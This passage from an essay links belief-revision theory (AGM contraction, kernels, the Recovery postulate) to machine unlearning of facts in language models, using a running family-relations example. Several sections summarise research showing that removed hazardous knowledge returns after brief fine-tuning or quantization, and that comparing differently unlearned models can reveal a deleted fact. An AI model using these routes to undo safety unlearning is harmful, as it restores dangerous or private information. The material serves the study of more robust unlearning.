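With the original four facts, the rule D→T puts D on the list, and the rule A∧B→T adds either A or B. No rule derives D, A or B, so the procedure stops with {T, D, A} or {T, D, B}.

The fourth step is necessary because a supporting fact may have support of its own. Suppose the model has also learned that Wyatt's sister is Zoe (S) and that Zoe's mother is Camila (M). Suppose also that a further rule, S∧M→D, gives siblings the same mother. Neither S nor M appears in any rule that leads directly to T, but if both stay after D is removed, they imply D again, and D implies T. So {S, M} is another kernel for T, and the procedure finds it only by examining D after listing D.

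D has to be on the list even if the model never learned it as a separate fact. In that case there is no separate D to delete, but S and M still lead to T through it. The search therefore covers the whole closure, and which facts the model learned separately matters only in the final step.

When the procedure finishes, every derivation of a listed fact uses at least one listed fact. Someone who starts from only unlisted facts can therefore never derive a listed one, including the target.

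The list may still be longer than necessary. With the fact W and its rule included, the procedure could choose A from A∧B and then, because W∧B contains no listed fact, choose B as well. This is the wasteful removal in the fourth row of the table. The pruning step goes through the removed facts in random order and restores any fact that does not make the target derivable again. It restores A, because B is gone, but not B, because B and W together imply T. This leaves the minimal set {T, D, B}.

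Testing the facts one at a time is enough. If a smaller removal were sufficient, at least one removed fact could be returned on its own without restoring the target, and the pruning step would have put it back. Each fact that stays out therefore in effect satisfies Fullness.

Doyle's truth maintenance systems already traced support in this way. One part of the program draws inferences while another records one or more *justifications* for each derived statement, each listing the statements it was derived from. When an assumption is removed, the system follows the record forwards and drops every derived statement whose justifications have all failed. When a contradiction appears, it follows the record backwards to find the assumptions responsible. Johan de Kleer's 1986 version stores the smallest sets of assumptions behind each derived statement, which are essentially its kernels.

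A language model has no such record, so the guarantee covers only the facts and rules that investigators supply. If they don't know that the model has learned about Zoe, the procedure will return {T, D, A} or {T, D, B}, and T will still follow from what the model knows.

### Why the best cut is hard to find

Both steps involve random choices, so running them again can produce a different minimal set. Wu and colleagues repeated the process and found between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half the facts in their benchmark. Deeply unlearning a single fact in that benchmark can require removing more than ten facts.

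A minimal set does not always have the fewest possible members. With W included, {T, D, B} has three members and {T, D, A, W} has four, but every member of each set is necessary. Minimality also doesn't determine which set is better, since the developer may care more about keeping some facts than others.

Wu and colleagues need these sets to score unlearning methods. Their measure, *recall*, compares the set U that a method removed with the minimal set U* that it came closest to removing completely:

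recall = max over all minimal sets U* of |U ∩ U*| / |U*|

where the vertical bars stand for the number of facts in a set. In the original example, a method that removes only T has a recall of one third. A method that removes T and D has a recall of two thirds, although anyone can still derive T from A and B. Recall is a measure of how much of the work a method has done, and only a score of 1 guarantees that the target no longer follows.

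Finding one minimal set is fairly easy, but finding the best one may be hard. If a target has n separate kernels of two facts each, each way of choosing one fact per kernel gives a different minimal cut, so there are 2ⁿ minimal cuts, or more than a billion when n is 30. Wu and colleagues note that computing recall exactly can be *NP-hard*, or at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

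When every kernel has two members, finding the smallest cut is the vertex cover problem. If each fact is a point and each kernel is a line between two points, the smallest cut is the smallest set of points that touches every line. The smallest cut will be easy to find in practice for some families of kernels, but this isn't guaranteed. Wu and colleagues take the maximum over only the minimal sets they found, so their estimate of recall can be too low but never too high.

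Engineers face the same problem when they look for faults in a machine. Wassermann's *Local Diagnosis* describes a circuit with three components, X, Y and Z, whose output is impossible if Y and Z are both working. The assumptions "Y works" and "Z works" form a *conflict set*, the counterpart of a kernel. A set that includes at least one assumption from every conflict set is usually called a *hitting set*. A diagnosis is a minimal hitting set, so here either Y or Z is broken. Raymond Reiter published a method for finding minimal hitting sets in 1987, and Ribeiro and Wassermann recommend it for finding minimal cuts. *A Simple and Effective ASP-Based Tool for Enumerating Minimal Hitting Sets* (2025) explains that engineers may want all the minimal hitting sets because together they cover every possible diagnosis of the fault.

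Wassermann reduces the work by searching only the part of the system connected to the observation. In a larger circuit with 11 components, that left three to consider. Wu and colleagues' backward search also saves work, because it starts from the target and never looks at families unconnected to the Floreses.

### Statements that contain several facts

Kernels and cuts depend on how the base divides information into statements. If A and B are separate statements, one can stay. But a model may have learned both from a single sentence, such as "Xavier, Camila's husband, is Wyatt's father". If the base contains only the combined statement A∧B, that statement is a kernel by itself and has to be removed whole.

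In *Contractions Based on Optimal Repairs*, Baader and Wassermann (2024) describe this dependence on wording and the risk of losing more consequences than necessary as disadvantages of deleting whole statements. For example, if the belief that Camila has a child is only derived from T and D, base contraction discards it with them, even though it does not reveal who the child is. Their alternative keeps as many consequences as possible, so it could weaken A∧B to A or to B instead of deleting it. For some logics, however, no such optimal repair exists.

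Lynn and Delgrande, in *Belief Base Contraction by Cutting Connections*, edit the statements themselves. They label each occurrence of a basic sentence in the base, work out which occurrences contribute to deriving the target, and replace some of those with a sentence that is trivially true. Suppose a base contains p, "if p then q" and "if q then r", and the target is r. Replacing q in the second statement turns it into "if p then something trivially true", which carries no information. This breaks the chain from p to r and leaves the other two statements unchanged. The same method can replace B in A∧B and keep A.

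Wu and colleagues' triples are too small to split, but real forget sets often consist of whole passages. A passage that mentions Wyatt's father may also mention the marriage and many other facts that the model could safely keep.

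## What should return when the fact is learned again

Suppose that a model has forgotten that Camila's child is Wyatt, along with some of the facts that implied it, and that someone later teaches it the target again. Should the other deleted facts come back as well? For a person's beliefs, AGM theory answers yes. Its postulate of Recovery,

K ⊆ (K÷p)+p

requires that anyone who gives up p and then adds it back ends up with every belief they started with.

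Everyday cases support the recovery postulate. Fermé and Hansson (2018), in *Criticism of the Model*, give the example of someone who feels in the pocket where he usually keeps his latchkey and doesn't find it. He stops believing that he has the key, finds it half a second later, and regains all his original beliefs. Olsson, in *Recovering From Tennant's Attack on Recovery*, traces the postulate to a principle of information economy, that giving up a belief and immediately restoring it should lose no information. If some other belief fails to return, the contraction must have removed more than it needed to.

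Recovery does not by itself keep losses small. In the smaller Flores case, full meet contraction by b reduces the eight beliefs in K to two, b→a and the trivial truth, yet adding b still restores all eight. Olsson defends Recovery against objections he considers bad, but he accepts that it is compatible with unreasonably large losses. He thinks it may still be necessary for keeping losses small.

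### The conditionals that restore the rest

The rest returns because every AGM contraction by b keeps conditionals like b→a ("if Camila's child is Wyatt, then his father is Xavier"). When a contraction removes a belief q along with its target p, it keeps p→q, so q follows again once p is added back. Fermé's *Contraction without Recovery* (1998) collects these conditionals into one set and observes that AGM contractions satisfy Recovery because they keep the whole set.

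In classical logic, p→q rules out only the case where p is true and q is false. Anyone who believes q is therefore committed to p→q for any p, even if they see no connection between the two.

Recovery has an odd effect when a person gives up many beliefs together. Suppose a forget set holds 100 facts. Each fact implies the statement "at least one of these facts is true", so contracting by that statement removes all 100. But by Recovery, the person still believes "if at least one of these facts is true, they all are". In terms of possible worlds, the contraction adds only worlds in which every fact on the list is false, so the person thinks that either all the facts are true or none are. Learning any one of them therefore restores the other 99. Fermé describes the version with two facts.

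The new information need not even come from the list. Fermé and Hansson report Niederée's result that if a person believes p and gives up "p or q", the remaining beliefs include "if q, then p", whether or not the person ever believed q. For example, p could be that Camila's child is Wyatt, and q that it rained in Lima last Tuesday. Someone who believes p, gives up "Camila's child is Wyatt or it rained in Lima last Tuesday", and then learns that it did rain has to conclude that Camila's child is Wyatt.

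### Cleopatra, George and the coin

The best-known counterexample to Recovery is Hansson's. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then explains that the book is a historical novel, so the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had a child. Later, the reader learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. The reader should believe this, but Recovery also brings back the beliefs that she had a son and that she had a daughter, which the reader has no new reason to hold.

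| What the reader has just learned | What is still possible under Recovery | What it seems reasonable to leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The book's contents | A son and a daughter | A son and a daughter |
| The book is a novel | Both, or neither | Both, only a son, only a daughter, or neither |
| Cleopatra had a child | Both | Both, only a son, or only a daughter |

The problem first appears in the second row. Under recovery, a contraction can add only worlds in which the target is false. The target here is that Cleopatra had a child, so the contraction cannot add worlds in which she had only a son or only a daughter. A reader who no longer trusts the book must therefore still believe that she had both or neither.

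In another of Hansson's examples, someone believes that George is a mass murderer, and therefore a criminal. New information makes them give up the belief that he is a criminal, so they must also give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. Then they learn that George is a shoplifter. Shoplifters are criminals, and the person has kept the belief "if George is a criminal, he is a mass murderer", so they must conclude again that he is a mass murderer. Fermé and Hansson give an arithmetical version. A person stops believing that a number is divisible by 2, and so also stops believing that it is divisible by 6. They then learn that it is divisible by 8, so they must conclude that it is also divisible by 6, and therefore by 24.

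In Levi's example, someone believes that a friend tossed a coin and that it landed heads. They come to doubt that there was a toss, and give up both beliefs. If they then learn that the friend did toss the coin, they should have no view on how it landed, but Recovery requires them to believe again that it landed heads. Even while they doubted the toss, Recovery required them to rule out that the friend tossed the coin and it landed tails.

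### Replies to the counterexamples

Fermé and Hansson report Makinson's reply that the examples use information that a belief set does not contain, such as the fact that the reader believes in Cleopatra's son only because of the book. Makinson accepts that counterexamples appear once an example relies on one belief being held only because of another. But he thinks Recovery is acceptable for a "naked" theory, a closed set of sentences with no record of which sentences support which.

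Hansson answered that actual human beliefs always come with such a structure. The man with the latchkey, for example, has a reason for each of his changes of mind. People have no intuitions about naked theories, so these theories provide neither counterexamples to Recovery nor examples in its favour.

Levi went further and argued that Recovery fails even for naked theories. AGM's remainders are the largest sets that don't imply the target, but Levi (2003), in *Counterexamples to recovery and the filtering condition*, contends that a larger closed set can have the same informational value as a smaller one inside it. For example, a person who doubts that there was a toss gains nothing from keeping "if there was a toss, the coin landed heads", so dropping it loses no informational value. This argument needs no record of which belief supported which. It does need a judgement about which information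 is worth having, which a naked theory also lacks, but this is a weak objection to Levi because AGM theory already needs a selection function from outside the belief set.

Glaister (2000), in *Recovery Recovered*, accepts the intuitions about the examples but denies that they conflict with Recovery. In his view, the examples misidentify what the person gave up. On his analysis, the reader who finds out that the book is a novel drops three statements together:

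- Cleopatra had a son or a daughter.
- She had a son or she had no daughter.
- She had a daughter or she had no son.

The second statement is logically equivalent to "if she had a child, she had a son", and the third to "if she had a child, she had a daughter". These conditionals caused the trouble. Without them, all four possibilities in the table are open, and learning that Cleopatra had a child restores neither the belief that she had a son nor the belief that she had a daughter. A form of Recovery still holds, because putting back all three statements would restore both beliefs.

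Glaister's reply protects the postulate by making it harder to apply. One must first work out which conditionals a person gives up along with a belief, and the six postulates don't help with that. In a review of *Recovery recovered*, Makinson saw some common ground with his own position. The context of a conversation may show that a speaker means to drop a belief and everything that depends on it.

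In *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery*, Chopra, Ghose and Meyer think the examples leave out who supplied the information. In their version, someone tells the reader that Cleopatra had no children. If the same informant later takes this back, the reader no longer has a reason to give up the beliefs that she had a son and a daughter, so both should return. If a different source reports that she had a child, the first informant's reasons still stand, and neither belief needs to return. The distinction is sensible, but it turns Recovery into a rule for undoing a change. A belief set does not record sources, so the original postulate applies in both cases.

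Hansson (1999), in *Recovery and epistemic residue*, examined Makinson's and Glaister's defences of Recovery. He concluded that it is defensible as a by-product of a deliberately simplified model, but that perfectly rational people would not have to satisfy it. A rejected belief can be expected to leave traces, but there is no reason they should always be enough to restore everything. That seems the fairest verdict on the examples, since the latchkey and the novel differ in whether the traces are enough.

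### Why it is hard to replace Recovery

In *On the status of the postulate of recovery* (1987), Makinson introduced the name *withdrawal* for operations that satisfy the other five basic postulates but not Recovery. The category is very broad, since those five postulates allow an operation to discard everything except the logical truths. Critics of Recovery therefore looked for another condition that would limit losses without restoring the belief that Cleopatra had a son.

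Core-retainment lets a contraction remove a belief only if that belief helps some part of K imply the target. Hansson (1991) proved in *Belief contraction without recovery* that, on belief sets, this condition and four of the other postulates together imply Recovery. Core-retainment appears much weaker than Recovery and had seemed a good candidate to replace it.

A set that implies p once p→q is added already implies p without it, which is also why every remainder contains p→q. Core-retainment therefore never allows a contraction by p to remove p→q, so adding p back restores q. Fermé and Hansson list two more conditions, one of them Relevance, that look more natural than Recovery but are equivalent to it on belief sets if the other basic postulates hold.

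Another approach removes the unwanted conditionals directly. Fermé contracts K by the target p and, separately, by a conditional p→q, where q is a belief that the first contraction removed. He then keeps only the beliefs common to both results. For Cleopatra, the conditional is "if she had a child, she had both a son and a daughter". Giving it up admits at least one world in which she had only a son or only a daughter. The operation satisfies the first five postulates but violates Recovery unless the conditional is a logical truth.

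Levi instead changed the options the selection function chooses from. A remainder of K adds exactly one world in which the target is false. Levi's options add one such world and may also add any number of worlds in which the target is true, such as the world in which the friend tossed the coin and it landed tails. Hansson and Olsson (1995), in *Levi Contractions and AGM Contractions*, characterised these contractions by a set of postulates. They also showed that the contractions satisfy both supplementary postulates if the selection follows a measure of informational value that never ranks a set below one of its subsets. They judged that Levi had constructed a well-behaved contraction without Recovery. Fermé and Hansson are less satisfied, because the general construction also permits very drastic contractions, including the one that discards everything but the logical truths.

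The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (July 2026 revision) says severe withdrawal is arguably the most plausible of the operations that don't satisfy Recovery, but that it too has a highly implausible property. It says the search for a plausible operation that contracts belief sets without satisfying Recovery is still open.

Belief bases do not have this difficulty. *Improving Recovery for Belief Bases*, by Johnson and Shapiro, gives the example of a base that contains s, d and "if s, then q". Removing "s or d" leaves only the conditional, and adding "s or d" back does not restore s, d or q. Likewise, if a contraction of the small Flores base keeps only the rule a→b, adding b back does not restore a, because b→a was lost along with a. Fuhrmann made this a general requirement, the "filtering condition" of Levi's title. If a contraction removes a belief to stop the base from implying the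 target, nothing should remain that was there only because of that belief.

Johnson and Shapiro regret this loss and want bases to satisfy a form of Recovery. In their view, adding "s or d" back shows in hindsight that the earlier removal was a mistake, so all its effects should be undone. Their system therefore records every base belief it has ever held. After a change, it can recompute which of these to accept, so a removed belief can return once the reason for removing it has gone.

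### Why a model should not satisfy Recovery

A developer who deletes facts to protect Camila would not want the model to keep a record of every deleted belief. The model may well encounter the target again in a user's message, a news article or a later round of training. If the model satisfied Recovery, learning this one fact again would bring back the name of Wyatt's father and everything else the developer had removed. As the George example shows, any statement that implies the target would do the same. If the deleted knowledge were dangerous, a person who already had one piece could use it to get the rest.

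The conditionals left after unlearning can reveal information even if nobody teaches the model the target fact again. A model that retains "if Camila's child is Wyatt, then his father is Xavier" could give the father's name to anyone who asks it to suppose that her child is Wyatt.

Sometimes everything should return, such as when a developer has deleted the wrong facts or discovers that an erasure request was fraudulent. This fits the distinction Chopra and colleagues draw, because the party that caused the deletion is taking it back. The developer can restore a saved copy of the old weights, so the model that users can reach doesn't have to contain a way to reverse its own unlearning.

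Even if an unlearning method violates Recovery, some deleted facts can return when the target is relearned. Suppose the developer removes the fact that Wyatt's father is Xavier, together with the facts about Wyatt's mother, but keeps the fact that Camila's husband is Xavier. A model that relearns that Camila's child is Wyatt can guess who his father is, since a mother's husband is usually the father. The guess depends on a fact that the developer chose to keep, and a model that never knew the father could make it too. It is therefore reasonable to require that relearning the target should restore only what anyone could infer from the target and the retained facts.

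### Relearning experiments

Deeb and Roger (2024) tested for this kind of return in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by training models a little more after unlearning. They used facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years when various events took place. They applied unlearning methods to all the facts in a set, retrained the model on some of them, and tested it on the others. For facts that the model had learned in its original training, accuracy on those left out of retraining returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. Since the facts used for retraining don't reveal the others, most of the information must still have been in the weights.

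Deeb and Roger also compared these facts with facts that the model had learned only in an extra round of fine-tuning. Their results suggest that tests on fine-tuned facts may overestimate how robust unlearning is. This matters for the benchmark of Wu and colleagues and for TOFU, because both test the removal of facts about invented people that models learned through fine-tuning.

Extra training can restore unlearned abilities even when the data doesn't come from the forget set. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki et al., 2025) examined a method that disrupts a model's internal activations on text about hazardous subjects. Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities.

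When harmless data have this effect, researchers call it *benign relearning*. Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that similar sentence structure contributes more to it than shared subject matter, which is a common explanation. Data with the same structure as the forget set brought back removed content even when the subjects didn't overlap, because such texts produce similar internal representations and change the weights in similar directions. If this holds for the Flores family, training on questions of the form "Who is the child of …?" about strangers could be a greater risk than training on an essay about the Floreses. When the researchers paraphrased the forget questions into many different structures before unlearning, benign relearning became much weaker.

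Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether unlearning is easy to undo simply because current methods imitate ignorance badly. They trained a model that had the unwanted abilities to match the outputs of a model that had never been trained on the unwanted data. The target behaviour was therefore exactly right, but a few steps of fine-tuning could still undo the unlearning. When they instead trained a randomly initialised network on the outputs of an unlearned model, the new network acquired the behaviour without the hidden abilities.

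Starting from random weights takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried adding noise to a copy of the unlearned model, then training the copy on the unlearned model's outputs. More noise makes the result more robust but takes more computation to repair. In tests on language and arithmetic, the strongest version was as robust as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data and needed 60–80% of the computation. These experiments removed whole abilities, such as a kind of arithmetic, so the results may differ for a single fact about a family.

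Information can return after unlearning even without further training. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, cite evidence that quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, can reveal information that unlearning had supposedly removed. They conclude that a model's failure to give an answer does not show that the knowledge is gone.

### Adding a belief and unmasking one

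In both Deeb and Roger's experiment and the example with 100 facts, learning some of the deleted facts again brings back the others, but probably for different reasons. Recovery concerns what follows when someone adds a sentence to a set of beliefs that no longer implies it. In the experiment, the information seems to have stayed in the weights, masked by unlearning until further training removed the mask.

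Ten unrelated examples do not imply the target, and rounding the weights adds no sentence, so under Recovery neither would restore anything. If K includes whatever the weights store, the target remained in K and the contraction failed the Success postulate. If K includes only what questions can bring out of the model, the target left K, but its return was not an expansion in AGM's sense. Either way, the experiments are no evidence for or against Recovery as a rule for rational belief change. They do show that asking a model questions after unlearning can mislead us about what it has lost.

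AGM theory implies that a model could fail a relearning test even if nothing in it were masked. Unlearning that worked as a flawless AGM contraction could leave the model with the belief that "either all of these facts are true or none are". After relearning some of the facts, the model could then infer the rest. Deeb and Roger chose their facts so that ordinary guessing would not work, but this doesn't rule out a leftover conditional of this kind. There is little reason to think that current unlearning methods produce such conditionals, since they adjust probabilities and do not compute remainders. But a method designed to remove as little as possible from a belief set would keep them.

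One could test between the two explanations by stating some of the removed facts in a prompt, without changing the weights. If the model then states the other removed facts, it may have kept a conditional. If those facts return only after further training, masking is more likely. The test would be rough, because a prompt might also help the model recall masked facts, and models often fail to draw conclusions that follow from what they are told.

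Leftover conditionals and masking also have different remedies. A developer could deal with leftover conditionals by treating the model's knowledge as a belief base, or by removing the conditionals along with the target, as Fermé and Glaister do. Neither approach would address masking, because a developer can choose the right facts to remove and still use a training method that leaves all of them in the weights.

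## What counts as the smallest loss

Even if a training method really deletes whatever facts a developer chooses, the developer still has to choose them. The obvious advice is to lose as little as possible, which can mean three things:

- Remove nothing unnecessarily. A removal is too large if part of it would have been enough.
- Remove as few facts as possible.
- Remove the facts that are worth least.

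These ways of measuring loss can lead to different choices. Suppose there are five facts about the Flores family. The developer must remove the target T (Camila's child is Wyatt) and D (Wyatt's mother is Camila). The other three are A (Camila's husband is Xavier), W (Xavier's wife is Camila) and B (Wyatt's father is Xavier). B implies T when combined with either A or W, so the developer must also remove either B or both A and W. B is worth 5 to the developer, and A and W are worth 2 each.

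| Removed besides T and D | Unnecessary removals | Number removed | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | None | 1 | 5 |
| A, W | None | 2 | 4 |
| A, B | A | 2 | 7 |

The first measure permits either of the top two rows. Counting the facts removed favours removing B, and adding up their value favours removing A and W. If every fact is worth something, the set with the fewest facts and the set with the least total value both satisfy the first measure, because leaving an unnecessary removal out of a set lowers both its size and its value.

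The value of two facts together need not be the sum of their separate values. A and W describe one marriage, so losing both may be hardly worse than losing one. Counting facts makes the marriage look like a larger loss only because the benchmark of Wu and colleagues has separate relations for husbands and wives.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes contraction both as removing nothing unnecessarily and as giving up as few beliefs as possible. For belief sets in a finite language, the two criteria are equivalent. Each possible world that a contraction adds halves the number of distinct beliefs, and every remainder adds exactly one world. All remainders are therefore the same size, so neither criterion distinguishes between them.

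### Why AGM does not simply keep the most

If a small loss were all that mattered, every contraction would be maxichoice and keep one whole remainder. *Minimal belief change, Pareto-optimality and logical consequence* (Schulte, 2002) illustrates the problem with a person who believes that two objects are on a table and has no view about a third. If they learn that the first object is not on the table and give up as little as possible, they must form a belief about the third.

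Someone who believes that the first object is on the table is committed to two odd conditionals: "if the first object is off the table, the third is on it" and "if the first object is off the table, the third is off it too". Together these imply that the first object is on the table, so to stop believing that, the person must give up at least one of them. Giving up both would lose more than necessary, so they keep one. If they then learn that the first object is off the table, they conclude either that the third is on it or that the third is off it, depending on which conditional they kept. The same argument applies to any other question. Alchourrón and Makinson proved in 1982 that anyone who revises their beliefs in this way ends up with an opinion on everything.

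Full meet contraction avoids this by keeping only what all the remainders share, but it loses far too much. Someone who gives up "Camila's child is Wyatt" would also stop believing that Paris is the capital of France, and would keep only "if Camila's child is Wyatt, Paris is the capital of France".

Full meet contraction nevertheless satisfies all the AGM postulates. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that AGM theory doesn't prevent the loss of beliefs unconnected with the change, and describes extra conditions that do. These divide a belief set into parts that share no basic vocabulary and protect the parts unrelated to the input, so the belief about Paris would be kept. They don't help in choosing between the beliefs about Wyatt's father and the marriage, because both belong to the same part.

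AGM's compromise is partial meet contraction, which keeps the beliefs that the best remainders share. Both objections are much weaker for belief bases. A base of family facts doesn't contain the odd conditionals, and full meet contraction of a base removes only facts that belong to some kernel, so it keeps the fact about Paris.

### Rott's two dogmas

In *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, Rott argues that AGM theory does not follow the principle of minimal change, although many of its leading authors, including Rott, have said it does. He argues against both the claim that people who accept new information should change their old beliefs as little as possible and the claim that, when they have a choice, they should give up their least entrenched beliefs.

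Rott proves, contrary to the first claim, that inclusion can never rank two different ways of accepting information that contradicts a person's beliefs. Suppose someone believes that Wyatt is Camila's child and that Xavier is Wyatt's father, and then learns that Wyatt is not Camila's child. They could keep or drop the belief about Xavier.

Keeping the belief that Wyatt is Xavier's child preserves an old belief, "Wyatt is Camila's child or Xavier's", but creates a new one, "Wyatt is Xavier's child and not Camila's". Dropping the belief about Xavier loses that old belief but avoids the new one. Each option therefore changes a belief that the other doesn't, and a similar pair of sentences exists for any two options. Counting the changes doesn't help either, because in the small example with four worlds, every consistent way of accepting the news differs from the original belief set in exactly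 eight beliefs.

Rott's result is more surprising: AGM's standard method can give up a more entrenched belief and keep a less entrenched one. Suppose a person is very sure that Wyatt is the child of Camila or Xavier, fairly sure that if Xavier is Wyatt's father, Wyatt is Camila's child, and less sure that Xavier is his father. They then learn that Wyatt is not Camila's child, so they can't keep both the if-then rule and the belief about Xavier. They are surer of the rule, but under AGM's method they give it up and keep the belief about Xavier. This is because they are surest that Wyatt is the child of one of the two, and ruling out Camila leaves Xavier.

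That seems a sensible way to reason, and Rott does not consider it a flaw in the method. He thinks the slogan is wrong, at least when applied to two conflicting beliefs in isolation. In his view, AGM theory is mainly about coherence, such as keeping beliefs consistent and making choices that fit together across cases. When several options are equally good, the theory treats them equally, even if that means losing more. He takes no position on whether people should be conservative about their beliefs.

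Only part of this argument applies to unlearning. Rott considers the reply that contraction only removes beliefs, so we can rank its results by inclusion. He answers that contraction is a step towards revision, and that a person who keeps more at that step may also end up with more new beliefs after adding the new information. Unlearning stops at contraction, so this answer has little force there, and a developer can say that one removal is needlessly larger than another. The point about entrenchment does apply. If the person in the example merely stopped believing that Camila's child is Wyatt, they would still lose the rule and keep the less entrenched belief about his father.

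### Losing value instead of information

Arló-Costa and Levi, in *A Complete Characterization of a Notion of Contraction Based on Information-Value*, reply that Rott gives up on minimal change too quickly. They propose to minimise the loss of informational *value*, not the loss of information. Their measure V gives each possible result of a contraction a number, and never gives a set a higher value than a larger set that contains it:

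if X ⊂ Y, then V(X) ≤ V(Y).

The two values can be equal, so some information may be worth nothing, as Levi says of the conditional about the coin toss.

Ties are harder to deal with. AGM theory recommends keeping only what the tied options have in common, but someone who wants to keep the most information, by ordinary measures, should choose one of the options instead. One such measure is 1 minus the probability that everything in the set of retained beliefs is true. In the small Flores example, if the four worlds are equally likely, keeping either the belief about the father or the rule with its converse leaves two worlds open and scores 1/2. Keeping only what these options share leaves three worlds open and scores 1/4.

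Arló-Costa and Levi avoid this result by requiring that what equally valuable options have in common be worth as much as each option. Suspending judgement is then always among the best choices. They say this requirement is part of what defines the kind of value they have in mind, but that amounts to building the desired answer into the measure.

The requirement seems wrong for unlearning. If removing B is exactly as great a loss as removing A and W, the requirement implies that removing all three is no greater a loss than either removal alone. But a model that has lost the facts about both the marriage and Wyatt's father is clearly less useful than one that has lost only one of them.

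Their main version also has a stronger condition, called Min:

V(X ∩ Y) = min(V(X), V(Y)).

Under Min, the common part of any two options is worth as much as the less valuable one. The resulting contraction obeys the same axioms as severe withdrawal, an operation that Rott and Maurice Pagnucco had studied on other grounds. It gives up every belief that is no more entrenched than the target. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, this means that for any two beliefs that are not logical truths, giving up at least one of them means losing the other. If someone can give up the belief that their car is outside and still believe that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, then they can't give up the belief about Shakespeare and keep the one about the car. A developer who deleted the target this way could lose a vast number of unrelated facts. A developer can still weigh information by its value without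 using Min.

### Additions and retractions as separate costs

Schulte thinks nobody has found a generally satisfactory way to measure the distance between two belief sets. He therefore borrows a weaker test from economics. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no available alternative is better in one respect without being worse in another. Schulte applies this test to two drawbacks of changing one's mind, losing old beliefs and gaining new ones.

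Keeping more old beliefs often means adding more new ones. Suppose someone believes that two objects are on a table, then learns that at most one of them is. They could conclude that the first is still there and the second isn't, which keeps one old belief but adds a new one about the second object. Or they could suspend judgment about each object, which loses more old beliefs but adds fewer new ones. Neither change is better on both counts, so both are Pareto-minimal.

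Schulte proves that accepting new information p is a Pareto-minimal change exactly when it meets three conditions: the new beliefs imply p, they all follow from the old beliefs together with p, and nothing changes if the person was already committed to p. These conditions rule out very little. Someone who learns a fact consistent with their beliefs could forget almost everything else and still meet them, because forgetting avoids the new conclusions they would otherwise have drawn. Schulte sees Pareto-minimality as necessary for a minimal change, but not always sufficient.

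A pure contraction adds no beliefs, so the test only rules out unnecessary losses. For a base of facts, the Pareto-minimal removals are therefore the minimal deep unlearning sets of Wu and colleagues. Real unlearning may also add false beliefs. For example, a model might start to name a stranger as Camila's child, and a developer might accept losing a few more true facts to prevent that.

### Choosing among the minimal sets

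Most facts in the benchmark have several known minimal sets, so this choice comes up constantly. Wu and colleagues treat all of the sets as equally good. Besides recall, they measure *accuracy*, the share of facts the model keeps among those outside the closest minimal set, so removing facts inside that set doesn't count as a loss. A method that removes {T, D, B} and one that removes {T, D, A, W} therefore both get perfect scores, as would a method that removed a large minimal set when a much smaller one was available.

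Any minimal set protects the target in a single model, but choosing among minimal sets arbitrarily becomes risky when there are several models. Suppose a developer removes T, D and B from one version of a model, and T, D, A and W from the next. Neither version alone implies the target, but anyone who can question both can learn from the first that Camila's husband is Xavier and from the second that Wyatt's father is Xavier, and infer that Camila's child is Wyatt.

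This is true of any two different minimal sets. Each leaves a remainder, so adding anything that only the other version kept brings the target back. A developer who reran Wu and colleagues' randomised procedure for each release could easily cause this problem. One developer could avoid the problem by recording the choice and reusing it, but that wouldn't help two companies that handle the same request separately.

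The cautious alternative is to keep only what every minimal removal would keep. In the example, this means removing all five facts. If all developers started with the same facts and rules, they would all remove the same facts, so combining their models would reveal nothing more than each model does alone. Removing the extra facts also protects somewhat against relearning. If the model relearns B, the target still doesn't follow as long as A and W are gone.

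The cautious removal can delete many more facts than a minimal set does. If a target has ten separate kernels of two facts each, a minimal set contains ten facts and the cautious removal contains twenty. If each kernel has three facts, the minimal set still contains ten, but the cautious removal contains thirty.

AGM's reason for caution doesn't really apply to unlearning either. A person who has equally good reasons to keep either of two beliefs, but can't keep both, may be right to suspend judgement about them. The developer has no such doubts about the marriage or Wyatt's father. It therefore seems better to choose one minimal set by a further criterion, such as the facts' value or entrenchment, and remove that same set from every version of the model. The developer would remove more only where separate models or unreliable deletion mean that the extra protection justifies the greater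 loss.

### Removing many targets together

Developers usually have a list of facts to remove. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes *package contraction*, which removes every item on a list, from *choice contraction*, which needs to remove only one. Unlearning normally requires package contraction.

Removing the targets one after another can give different results depending on the order. Suppose the model also holds O, the fact that Xavier's brother is Omar. The developer wants to remove two targets: that Camila's child is Wyatt, which follows from A and B, and that Wyatt's uncle is Omar, which follows from B and O. This example leaves out W and D and assumes that the model never learned either target directly. The developer values O most, then B, then A, and removes each target by giving up the less valuable of its two supporting facts.

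| Procedure | Facts removed | Facts left |
|---|---|---|
| Camila's child first, then the uncle | A, B | O |
| The uncle first, then Camila's child | B | A, O |
| Both targets considered together | B | A, O |

In the first row, the developer gives up the marriage to protect Camila, then has to give up Wyatt's father anyway to protect the uncle, so the marriage could have stayed. On a belief base, the developer can avoid this unnecessary loss by listing the kernels of all the targets and looking for one minimal cut through the whole list.

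For belief sets, Chandler and Booth (2025), in *Parallel Belief Contraction via Order Aggregation*, defend a different method. They contract the original beliefs by each target separately, then keep only what survives every one of these contractions:

K÷{p₁, …, pₙ} = (K÷p₁) ∩ … ∩ (K÷pₙ)

The order of the contractions no longer matters. Chandler and Booth prove that if the separate contractions satisfy the AGM postulates, the combined contraction satisfies natural versions of those postulates for lists. Their method can keep the disjunction "at least one of these is true", whereas contracting by that disjunction removes it.

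But their method can lose more than necessary. Applied to the facts in the table, it would remove A to unlearn the fact about Camila's child and B to unlearn the fact about the uncle, leaving only O. More generally, if the method removes a belief for one list of targets, it also removes that belief when another target is added. André Fuhrmann and Hansson rejected the method for this reason. Chandler and Booth side with the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who replied that the objection needs an independent argument for the weaker principles that Fuhrmann and Hansson prefer.

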